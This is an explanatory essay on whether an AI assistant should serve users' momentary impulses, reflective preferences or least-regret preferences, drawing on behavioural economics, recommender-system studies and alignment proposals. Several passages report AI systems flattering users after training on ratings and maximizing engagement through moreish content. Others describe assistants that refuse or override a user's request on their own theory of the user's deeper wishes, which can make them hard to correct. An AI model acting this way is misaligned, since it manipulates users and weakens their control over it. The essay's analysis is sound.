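# Which preferences an AI assistant should serve: momentary impulses, reflective preferences, or what one would least regret

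## Three answers to what a person wants

Developers generally intend an AI assistant to do what its user wants. But people want different things at different times, so a developer who sets out to serve a user's preferences has to decide which ones. The assistant could serve what the user wants in the moment, what they would want after thinking it over, or what they would least regret afterwards. Each is a possible *target*, the kind of preference a developer designs or trains the assistant to satisfy.

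Suppose a user tells the assistant at noon that they want to be asleep by midnight, then at 23:40 asks it to play another episode of a series. The two requests conflict, and the next morning the user will have an opinion about whichever one the assistant followed.

### Why the plan changes

Suppose the episode is worth 6 to the user while they watch it, the resulting tiredness is worth −10 the next day, and they halve the value of anything that isn't immediate. At noon, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future, so watching is worth 3 − 5 = −2, compared with 0 for going to bed, and the user plans to sleep. At 23:40, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the tiredness is still in the future. Watching is now worth 6 − 5 = +1, so the user asks for the episode, even though they have learned nothing new since noon.

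Economists call this pattern time inconsistency: a person's ranking of the same two options depends on when they do the ranking. Its cause in the example is present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever comes immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give the standard formula, which in its written-out form is

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Here Uₜ is how good a course of action looks at time t, each u is the benefit or burden felt at one moment, δ is ordinary patience about the future, and β is the extra penalty on everything later than now. In the example, δ is 1 and β is 0.5.

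Impatience alone would not produce the reversal. If β is 1, and noon, the episode and the next day are each one time step apart, watching is worth 6 − 10δ at 23:40 and 6δ − 10δ² at noon. The noon value is the 23:40 value multiplied by δ, so both have the same sign and the user never changes their mind. If β is below 1 and δ is 1, the noon value is β(6 − 10), which is negative for any such β, but the 23:40 value is 6 − 10β, which is positive when β is below 0.6. A user with β at 0.5 will break their plan for any episode worth between 5 and 10.

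The same bias explains procrastination. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that nearly everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would put the work off if asked on April 1.

In the 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin also distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own reversals, from naive people, who do not. This affects how an assistant should read the noon message. A naive user expects to go to bed and may only be reporting a plan. A sophisticated user expects the 23:40 request and may be asking the assistant to refuse it. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

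A change of mind at 23:40 may also have a cause other than present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists too readily blame present bias for behaviour that has other causes, such as habit or wrong predictions of one's own future tastes. For example, the user may have misjudged at noon how tired they would be by midnight.

The formula also does not determine which of the two valuations an assistant should respect. One proposal is to prefer an option only if it is better from every point in time, but that test gives no answer here because the user favours sleep at noon and the episode at 23:40. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour "long-run utility", which amounts to setting β at 1, so watching scores 6 − 10 = −4. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion, and their preference for this one is a judgement about welfare that measuring β could not establish.

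The post *Humans are not agents* describes a harder case than late-night television, where the long-run view seems obviously right. A person does not want to live past a hundred but, in every year of their life, wants to live until the next. Neither wish looks like a lapse. One could ask the person which wish should take priority, but according to the post, people often have no settled view on such questions, and their answer may depend on who discusses it with them first.

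### Who judges, when, and with what information

Under all three definitions, the user, rather than the developer or an outside expert, judges what the user wants. The definitions differ in when the user judges and what they know at the time.

A *momentary preference* is what a person is inclined to choose at the moment of choice, even on impulse. A user choosing at 23:40 judges by whatever they know and feel at that time.

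A *reflective preference* is what a person would want after calm deliberation with the relevant facts, before they know how their choice turns out. It is close to what the philosopher Richard Arneson calls "ideally considered preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) quotes his account of them as the preferences one would have "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood", after thorough deliberation and without errors of reasoning. The person whose judgment counts is therefore partly hypothetical. The noon message is good evidence of what this person would want, but someone can be calm at noon and still be wrong about the facts. The entry adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out these preferences from a person's actual ones.

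A *least-regret preference* is for the option a person would regret least when looking back on the choice and its consequences. ("Regret" has its ordinary meaning here, rather than any of its technical meanings in decision theory and machine learning.) The answer can depend on whether the user looks back the next morning or a year later. By then they know how things turned out, but only for the option they took. A user who watched the episode knows how tired they are the next morning, but has to imagine how they would have felt if they hadn't watched it.

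Small changes to the example make the three targets diverge. Unless the table gives another figure, the episode is still worth 6, tiredness subtracts 10, and the user at 23:40 still halves the value of anything in the future.

| Case | Momentary | Reflective | Least-regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free morning: tiredness will cost only 2 | Watch | Watch | Watch |
| Temptation: the original example | Watch | Sleep | Sleep |
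| Missing facts: the user expects an exam, which would raise the cost to 14, but the school has moved it and the true cost is 4 | Sleep | Watch | Watch |
| Luck: snow that nobody forecast closes the office, and the cost turns out to be 1 | Watch | Sleep | Watch |
| Changed values: by morning the user cares more about the series and less about being alert | Watch | Sleep | Watch by the new values, sleep by the old |

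The reflective preference can be the more indulgent one. In the missing-facts case, the user goes to bed for an exam that has been rescheduled, and would have stayed up had they known. An assistant can easily bring the user's momentary preference into line with the other two by mentioning the new date. More information would not help the tempted user, who already knows they will be tired.

What a person would choose on reflection can differ from what they would least regret, because regret also depends on luck. Going to bed was the sensible choice given the odds, but the user may still wish they had watched. If the person's values change, the definition of least regret also does not specify whether they should judge the choice by their old values or their new ones.

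All three definitions also assume that the person already has a preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) disputes this, describing preferences as layered across time horizons and partly constructed in the interaction with an AI system, so that a preference recorded at one moment can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists hold a similar view of choice in general. They think people put an overall preference together when someone asks for it, and that the way the question is framed affects the result. If that is right, there may be no fact about what the user "really" wanted at noon beyond what a particular way of asking would have brought out. The definitions remain usable, but an assistant that asks a user to reflect is then helping to form the preference as well as learning about it.

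### Instructions, wellbeing and pleasure

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, often start from a list in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The list covers instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. *Position* (2024) restates each entry in one line. Its line for informed preferences is that the system does what I would want it to do "if I were rational and informed", which is nearly the same as serving reflective preferences. No entry refers to a judgement the person makes afterwards, so serving what a person would least regret is an addition to the list.

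An instruction can express any of the three preferences. A user who calmly types "I want to be asleep by midnight" at noon may type "Play the next episode" on impulse at 23:40. An assistant that always obeys the latest instruction would serve this user's momentary impulses, but the same rule would serve the reflective preferences of someone who only gives considered instructions.

Wellbeing is what is good for the person, whether or not they want it. A person can reflectively prefer something that does them no good. Suppose the user's sister directed the episode, and the user decides at noon, knowing every relevant fact, to stay up for the broadcast for her sake and be exhausted the next day. An assistant that serves reflective preferences plays the episode, while one that serves wellbeing might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's choices reflect their concern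 for others and their moral commitments as well as their own welfare, which makes it hard to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

Pleasure is different again, because people can be moved to choose things they do not enjoy. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from "experienced utility", how good or bad it feels. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them, and an observer who looked only at his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good.

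Experienced utility comes in two versions. *Instant utility* is the pleasure or distress a person reports in the moment. *Remembered utility* is their later verdict on the whole episode. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants held a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds at 14°C and once for the same 60 seconds plus another 30 in which the water warmed to 15°C. Although the longer trial added to the total pain, 69 per cent of the 32 participants chose it when asked which to repeat, including 17 of the 21 who had felt the pain ease towards the end.

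The paper's explanation is a "peak-end" rule, which says that people remember an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among colonoscopy patients whose procedures varied widely in length, the correlation with later overall ratings was only 0.03 for duration, but 0.67 for the peak-end average. The paper cautions that the rule may not carry over to a whole evening or a career decision, because all of these episodes were brief and the people in them were passive.

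A least-regret preference differs from remembered utility because it depends on comparing options and on consequences that go well beyond the experience itself. But it still relies on memory, so a user who watches three dull episodes and one with a superb ending may remember a good night and regret little, even if they were bored for most of it.

### Reading preferences from behaviour

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from someone's choices, on the assumption that people choose what they want. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. On the simplest version of the rule, one option is at least as good as another if the person ever picks it when both are available. If the noon message counts as a choice, the user has picked sleep over the episode and also the episode over sleep. The rule then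 classes them as indifferent between the two, although they had a preference both times.

A defender could reply that the noon message was only talk. On that view, the only choice on record is the one at 23:40, so the revealed preference matches the momentary one. This tends to happen in software that learns from clicks. The two need not match, though. If the user had set a bedtime lock at noon, that too would have been a choice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since people's choices may be misinformed or harmful, or may reflect adaptation to their circumstances.

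Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who relies on revealed preference refills the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The paper, which models user engagement, calls the guest's impulsive side "system 1" and the forward-looking side "system 2", and treats the wishes of system 2 as the person's actual preferences. That last step is an assumption of the model, and it amounts to choosing something like reflective preferences as the target from the start.

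The popular labels System 1 and System 2 need some care. Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book, uses System 1 for quick, automatic mental activity and System 2 for activity that demands effort and attention. He calls the two "fictitious characters" and stresses that neither has a home in any one part of the brain. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, go much further and call the flaws of dual-process theory fatal. Even as shorthand, the labels do not match the distinction between momentary impulses and reflective preferences. Automatic judgement is often excellent, as when a chess master sees a strong move, and people can use slow, effortful reasoning to talk themselves into watching a fourth episode.

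### Training on human judgements

Many assistants learn what people want partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and requests. They then collect people's comparisons of two or more answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing for it too strongly can make the assistant worse.

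This recipe doesn't determine which preferences the assistant serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that a reward function can encode any of the goals on Gabriel's list, depending on how developers learn it. Inferring a goal directly from behaviour fits the revealed-preference view, while methods that try to correct for people's biases are closer to informed preferences. With RLHF, much depends on when people give their judgement. Someone comparing two answers on a screen judges them before anyone has acted on either. A developer could instead ask the user the next morning and train on that reply with the same algorithm.

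## Serving momentary impulses

An assistant that serves momentary preferences plays the episode at 23:40. It may still have the noon message on record, but the user now wants something else, and the assistant acts on the current preference.

One can defend serving momentary impulses without thinking that they are wise. The main arguments are that the assistant has no standing to overrule the user, that it has no reliable way to find out what a calmer version of them would want, and that it is arguably safer if it does what people ask. Defenders can add that a sudden wish may be just as much a person's own as a plan.

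### The user's authority

When a user and an assistant disagree about what the user wants, the user is usually right. The user knows how tired they feel and how much they care about tomorrow, and tells the assistant very little of this.

Respect for users' preferences is also the usual justification for recommender systems, which select posts, videos and products for people. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe the standard account, in which these systems estimate what users prefer and use the estimates to recommend good items. They argue that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

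One difficulty is that the user was as much the authority on their own wants at noon as at 23:40. A defender could reply that the latest wish should count, just as the latest will does. This reply has some force, because the later wish often rests on newer information. By 23:40 the user may have heard that tomorrow's meeting is off, or may be less tired than they expected.

But people sometimes use their authority to restrict what they can do later. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes software for limiting one's own screen time as a commitment device, a limit that people set in advance on their later choices because they don't trust themselves to keep to a goal. Designers and researchers have built hundreds of these tools, and according to *SwitchTube* the stricter ones generally reduce screen time more. Someone who installs one has already decided which of their wishes should take priority, so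 it is hard to say that an assistant defers to the user if it lifts the block at the first request.

Edelman develops a view in which people know best, but their revealed preferences are not conclusive evidence of their values. He accepts that anyone who holds this view must offer another source of information about values, and that this source should keep much of the detail and robustness that make choices so useful.

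### Whether an impulse is the user's own

One could also discount the 23:40 request by arguing that the impulse behind it merely happens to the user, whereas the plan is really their own.

Meta-preferences, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) define as preferences about one's own preferences, offer a useful way to test this. They call enjoying a film a righteous pleasure if the viewer is content to enjoy it and a guilty pleasure if the viewer wishes they didn't. Dislikes divide in the same way. For example, a person may hate exercise but wish they liked it.

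A spontaneous want can be as much a person's own as a plan, so spontaneity alone doesn't determine which of these groups a want belongs to. Someone who phones an old friend on a whim may fully endorse the whim. Someone with a ten-year plan to become a lawyer may have taken it over from their parents and wish they could be rid of it.

That is a reason not to dismiss impulses, but a weak reason to always serve them, since guilty pleasures are often spontaneous too. A request for another episode looks the same whether or not the user is happy to be making it. To tell the difference, the assistant would have to learn about the user's meta-preferences, which goes beyond serving what they want in the moment.

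It is also unclear whether the meta-preference should take priority. Someone might wish not to enjoy trashy television only because they worry about what friends would think. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) mentions a minority of economists who think that preferences, if they exist, are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their preferences.

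### What a choice reveals

The user asked for the episode, but nobody has observed them deliberate calmly and choose sleep. A defender of momentary preferences can therefore claim to rely on evidence rather than a guess.

Economists and psychologists have long trusted what people do over what they say. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal. Economists infer preferences from such choices, a method called revealed preference, and psychologists inherited a similar habit from behaviourism. Stafford thinks this approach is only partly right.

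We can observe what people choose, but we have to infer that they wanted it. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from a research centre at Berkeley, summarizes an article in which Jonathan Stray and colleagues explain that we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, just by watching their choices. Suppose a streaming service starts recommending the documentaries that subscribers say they want, and more of them cancel. They may have preferred crime shows all along, or they may have wanted the documentaries but been too tired to watch them, and the cancellations don't show which.

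So both targets involve some conjecture. Serving momentary impulses assumes that people choose what they want, an assumption that is easy to overlook because it is so often true.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues work out what happens when a platform relies on that conjecture and the conjecture is false. The platform in their model is designed to make its users as well off as possible, but it has data only on what they do, so the problem would remain even if nobody made money from advertising.

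In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. System 2, the forward-looking self, gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Otherwise, it gets nothing more from the session. Staying always means giving up W, what the user could have gained by doing something else.

System 1, the impulsive self, reacts only to the item just seen. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", the item hooks system 1 and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep the session going.

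A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items that system 2 wants, each worth v̄ − W once the cost of staying is subtracted. In the second, they see an average of p/(1 − p) further items that system 2 doesn't want, and each of these costs W. Adding the phases gives the average net benefit to system 2, E[S], and the average number of items in a session, E[T]:

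E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first line comes out negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 3 and q is 0.5, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
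| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

The platform can see session length but not net benefit. As p rises from 0 to 0.75, sessions grow from two items to five, which looks like success to the platform, but the benefit to system 2 falls from 4 to 1. At 0.8, sessions are longest and the benefit is zero. Above 0.8 the user quits, with no earlier sign of this in the session data. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives system 2 zero benefit.

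Longer sessions can also come with greater benefit. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the average session doubles to four items and the benefit doubles to 8. Someone who looked only at session length could not tell this improvement from the deterioration in the table.

Moreish content can also be good for system 2, since what makes a series hard to stop watching may also make it better. Suppose each item's value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ is 3 + 2p. The benefit then peaks at 5, when p is 0.5, compared with 4 for content that has no pull at all. Sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.88, where the benefit has fallen to zero. A platform that maximized session length would therefore raise p well above the value that is best for system 2.

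Engagement can also be misleading when impulses play no part. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the content that produces the longest sessions with the content that benefits system 2 most. They show that if the two differ and the first is no more moreish, it must hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spread a simple answer over six messages would have the same fault.

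In the model, watching behaviour works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, because maximizing engagement then gives system 2 nearly the best result available. Some behaviour is also more informative about system 2's preferences than the rest. Opening the app is system 2's decision, so a platform that loses visitors while its remaining sessions get longer has reason to worry. The platform could also insert a suggested break and see how many people leave.

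### What the model leaves out

A defender of momentary preferences can accept the model's arithmetic and still reject its conclusion that users are worse off, because the model takes system 2 as the true self and gives no weight to what system 1 gets from the extra items. If system 1's benefit counted for 1 per item, each extra item would exactly offset the time it took, and the total benefit would stay at 4 however long the session ran. If it counted for 2, the longest session in the table would be the best one.

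The prediction that users suddenly quit is harder to dismiss, because it is about what people do. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users, which would be puzzling if they had wanted every long session.

The model also assumes that system 2 is sophisticated in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense, meaning that it foresees what system 1 will do. A naive user facing a p of 0.9 would expect a benefit of 4, get −5, and might well come back the next day with the same expectation. So a user who keeps returning hasn't necessarily found the visits worthwhile.

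### What Twitter's ranking showed people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter to test whether its ranking system gives people what they say they want. In April 2023 the system ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

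The team recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 responses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid the page. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

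Overall, they rated the tweets that the ranking had picked 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so this is a very small difference. For political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. With "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, political tweets averaged about 0.47 when the ranking had picked them and about 0.52 in the chronological set. People were therefore fairly willing to see both kinds, but somewhat less keen on the ones the system predicted would engage them.

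Readers also saw anger in 62 per cent of the ranked political tweets, compared with 52 per cent of the chronological ones. Ranked tweets overall left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. The extra time therefore came with almost no gain in what people said they wanted, and with a loss on politics.

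One would expect this if engagement partly measures moreishness, but the evidence has limits. Because of the overlay, the audit compares the system's predictions with people's stated wants, and it didn't record whether participants would have clicked. They answered right after reading each tweet, which left little time for deliberation, and nobody asked them again later. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey.

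Milli and colleagues then built an alternative timeline from the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The team suggests that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a developer can't expect to remove bias simply by replacing clicks with considered answers. The pool was small, though, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side.

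### Obedience and safety

The safety argument applies most clearly to assistants that act on a user's behalf. A developer can build an assistant to do what the user currently wants without first working out the user's values. The user can see whether it did what they asked and stop it if it didn't. An assistant that acts on a theory of the user's deeper wishes is harder to correct, because the theory may imply that the user doesn't really mean the correction.

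*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this trade-off mathematically. In its model, a human gives orders to a robot that doesn't know the human's preferences, and the robot decides whether to follow each order. The human knows what they want and can make mistakes, but is more likely to give a good order than a bad one. An ideal robot estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far, then does whatever best satisfies them according to that estimate. The paper proves that, unless the human is perfectly rational, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys, and that it must sometimes disobey to do so.

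The proof assumes that the robot knows what kinds of things the human might care about. When the authors left some of these out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant ones, it became more obedient and still did better than the one that always obeyed. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

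In the bedtime example, suppose the assistant considers sleep and entertainment but doesn't know that the user's sister directed tonight's episode. It might confidently refuse a request that the user had thought about all week. An assistant that simply obeyed would correctly grant the request, even without knowing about the sister.

But this argument supports following orders, including earlier ones such as "Don't let me watch anything after eleven", which means refusing the 23:40 request. Many systems that serve momentary preferences also act without orders. They predict what the user will accept and offer it, and the user can't easily check the basis for the prediction. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user doesn't seem to be in charge during the second phase of a session, when system 2 wants to leave and system 1 keeps going.

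In the obedience model, the user's mistakes are also random, whereas present bias pushes the user's choices in the same direction every night. A robot that treated this bias as random error would infer from thirty late requests for another episode that the user prefers television to sleep. It would then serve the impulse, even though it was trying to infer the user's preferences rather than simply follow orders.

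### How such an assistant behaves

An assistant that serves only momentary impulses acts on the latest request and does not bring up earlier plans. If a student asks it to finish an essay, it writes the essay, even if the student said last week that they wanted to learn to write. If it can act unprompted, it suggests whatever the user is most likely to accept, so it may queue up the next episode before anyone asks. Training on thumbs-up ratings strengthens this tendency and can teach the assistant to flatter.

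For some people this becomes a problem. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions of chatbot addiction and looks for the "hooks" that draw people into sustained use. It distinguishes escapist roleplay, artificial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people pursue one question after another. Reddit posts can illustrate these patterns but can't show how common they are.

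Session length may be a poor warning sign of dependence on chatbots. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI with others who did not. The dependent group used chatbots more often, and their use had grown more over time, but their sessions did not differ significantly in length from the other group's. This complicates the two-selves model, in which opening the app is always a considered decision, because people may open an assistant that answers in seconds on impulse.

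### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Even sensible requests could add up to something the user wouldn't have chosen. Asking an assistant for a recipe is quicker than phoning one's mother, but a person who always asks the assistant may end up phoning her less.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested for effects of this kind. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 per cent of whom said they used it most often for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of popular assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the ban.

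Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI system. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological wellbeing or time spent working. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

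Because the assignment was random, this is fairly good evidence that the ban itself reduced loneliness a little. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, and 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the ban, compared with 74 per cent of the other group. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing answers, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about who dropped out.

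The experiment measured wellbeing and does not by itself show that users wanted to stop using AI. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and paid the two-week group an $80 bonus for complying. Someone who accepts money to stop may intend to start again once the payments end. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not statistically significant. A user who knew these results could also reasonably decide that the help is worth a slight increase in loneliness. Researchers could test whether people wanted to stop by offering them the same block afterwards, without paying them, and counting how many kept it on.

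### When the impulse is the right guide

For many requests, the three kinds of preference agree. Someone who asks for a train time, a translation or a quieter song wants it now, would still want it after thinking about it, and won't regret it later. These requests come close to the conditions under which Kleinberg and colleagues find that behaviour is a good guide to what people want, because something like a train timetable doesn't tempt people to keep looking at it. An assistant that asked users to reconsider such requests would be tiresome and probably paternalistic.

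The same can be true of pleasures that a person didn't plan. A traveller may suddenly want to leave the motorway and see the coast only because the sun has come out. If they have nowhere to be, the assistant should just change the route. Likewise, the user whose next morning is free can have their episode at 23:40.

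## Serving reflective preferences

An assistant that serves reflective preferences goes by the noon message at 23:40. It treats the request for another episode as a probable lapse, unless the user has learned something since noon. Beyond this example, it is harder to say what someone would want "on reflection", because writers use the phrase for at least three things: what a person says when asked calmly, what they want to want, and what they would want if fully informed and clear-headed.

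### Three versions of reflection

In the simplest version, the assistant stores what the user says they want when asked at a quiet moment. The user can later read and correct the answer, which is a considerable advantage over guessing what a hypothetical self would want. But the answer reflects any false beliefs the user holds. A user who hasn't heard that the school has moved the exam will calmly say that they want to sleep. Calm people also describe themselves as they would like to be.

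The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed the second version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and illustrates it with three drug addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him. Someone who knew only that all three took the drug would think they wanted the same thing.

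Wanting to have a desire differs from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, a scriptwriter might want to feel a cliffhanger make them crave the next episode, but still want to be asleep by midnight. An assistant that serves second-order desires therefore has to ask which desire the user wants to act on.

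The third version replaces the preferences of the actual person with those of an improved one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces this idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. In its example, someone wants to drink from a glass that they think holds water, but it holds bleach. What is good for this person seems to be what they would want if they knew what was in the glass. Richard Brandt's 1979 account keeps the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

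But a fully informed person needs different things from an uninformed one. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, while their fully informed counterpart already knows and has no wish to look it up. The episode raises the same problem, because a fully informed user would already know how it ends. Peter Railton's 1986 definition avoids this by using what the informed person "would want himself to want" in his actual situation. Michael Smith similarly asks what advice a fully rational version of a person would give the actual one. Connie Rosati named such accounts ideal-adviser theories.

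In the original bedtime example, all three versions probably favour sleep, but in the case of the moved exam, only the third favours the episode. Or suppose a user plans early nights out of lifelong habit but wishes they had more appetite for fun. Asked at noon, they say "sleep", but they want their desire for the episode to win. Their fully informed self's advice would depend on how that self weighs the habit against the wish, and more facts about television or tiredness wouldn't settle that.

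### Why reflection might have authority

The argument for reflection is most convincing in the bleach case. The person reaching for the glass wants a drink of water, and serving their momentary preference would give them bleach instead. Once someone tells them what is in the glass, they put it down and are grateful. An assistant is equally justified in mentioning the exam's new date.

A second argument applies even when the user knows all the facts. At 23:40 the user still cares about being alert tomorrow, but present bias halves the weight of that concern. Calm deliberation gives it full weight. On this view, reflection applies the user's own standards, because it takes account of everything the user cares about, including things that are easy to neglect at the time.

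People also act as if their reflective preferences have authority over their impulses. They sleep on large decisions and ask friends to stop them from sending angry messages. A defender of impulses can answer that people do this selectively. They rarely ask friends to stop them from working late, though on reflection they might want that too. Someone may also say "I know I should go to bed" only because it sounds respectable.

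These arguments are more convincing for means than for ends. If the user wants to be alert and wrongly thinks the episode lasts 20 minutes, reflection corrects a mistake. But a user torn between a life with many late nights and one with many early mornings may already know everything relevant about both. Further thought might lead them to a decision, but it can't be defended as correcting a factual error, because they hadn't made one. Much of the dispute about reflective preferences concerns choices between ends like these.

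### How far an assistant should extrapolate

Writers on alignment have adopted versions of the idea that differ greatly in how far an AI system may depart from what the user has said.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed "act-based" agents, which choose each action according to the user's short-term preferences on reflection. The short post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* describes these as what a person would want for the near future after thinking about it at length. In the post's analogy with AlphaZero, a chess program, the long-term preference is to win. The short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests immediately, and the short-term preference on reflection is the move it would pick after searching extensively through possible continuations. A reply to the post adds that, with ideal reflection, the value of a move is the probability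 of winning after making it.

"Short-term" describes the action the assistant is considering, but the action's later consequences still count, just as a chess move is judged by its effect on the end of the game. When the user makes the request at 23:40, the assistant considers what they would want it to do if they had ages to think about it, taking into account how tired they would be the next day. It does not reorganize the user's life around a theory of their deepest goals.

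The proposal thus allows a lot of hypothetical thought about a small decision. Christiano expects that people, on reflection, would generally want to stay informed and keep control of the assistant, so an accurate estimate of their reflective preferences should include those wishes. But if the estimate is bad, the assistant may be as hard to correct as any other that acts on a theory of the user's deeper wishes.

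Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal goes much further and distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In an example that LessWrong's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* retells, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, so handing him A doesn't help him.

In 2004, Yudkowsky extended this from supplying one missing fact to changing a person's whole outlook. He describes what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The last clause brings in second-order desires. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. Yudkowsky intended his proposal for humanity as a whole and for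 an AI far more capable than any person. Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss the version for one individual, which they call Personal CEV.

The extrapolation has almost no upper limit, but Yudkowsky restricts what the AI may do with the result. According to the LessWrong entry, "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts of the extrapolation that agree. Where a person's reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. So if some extrapolated versions of the user favour a life of late nights and others do not, the AI has no authority to choose between those lives.

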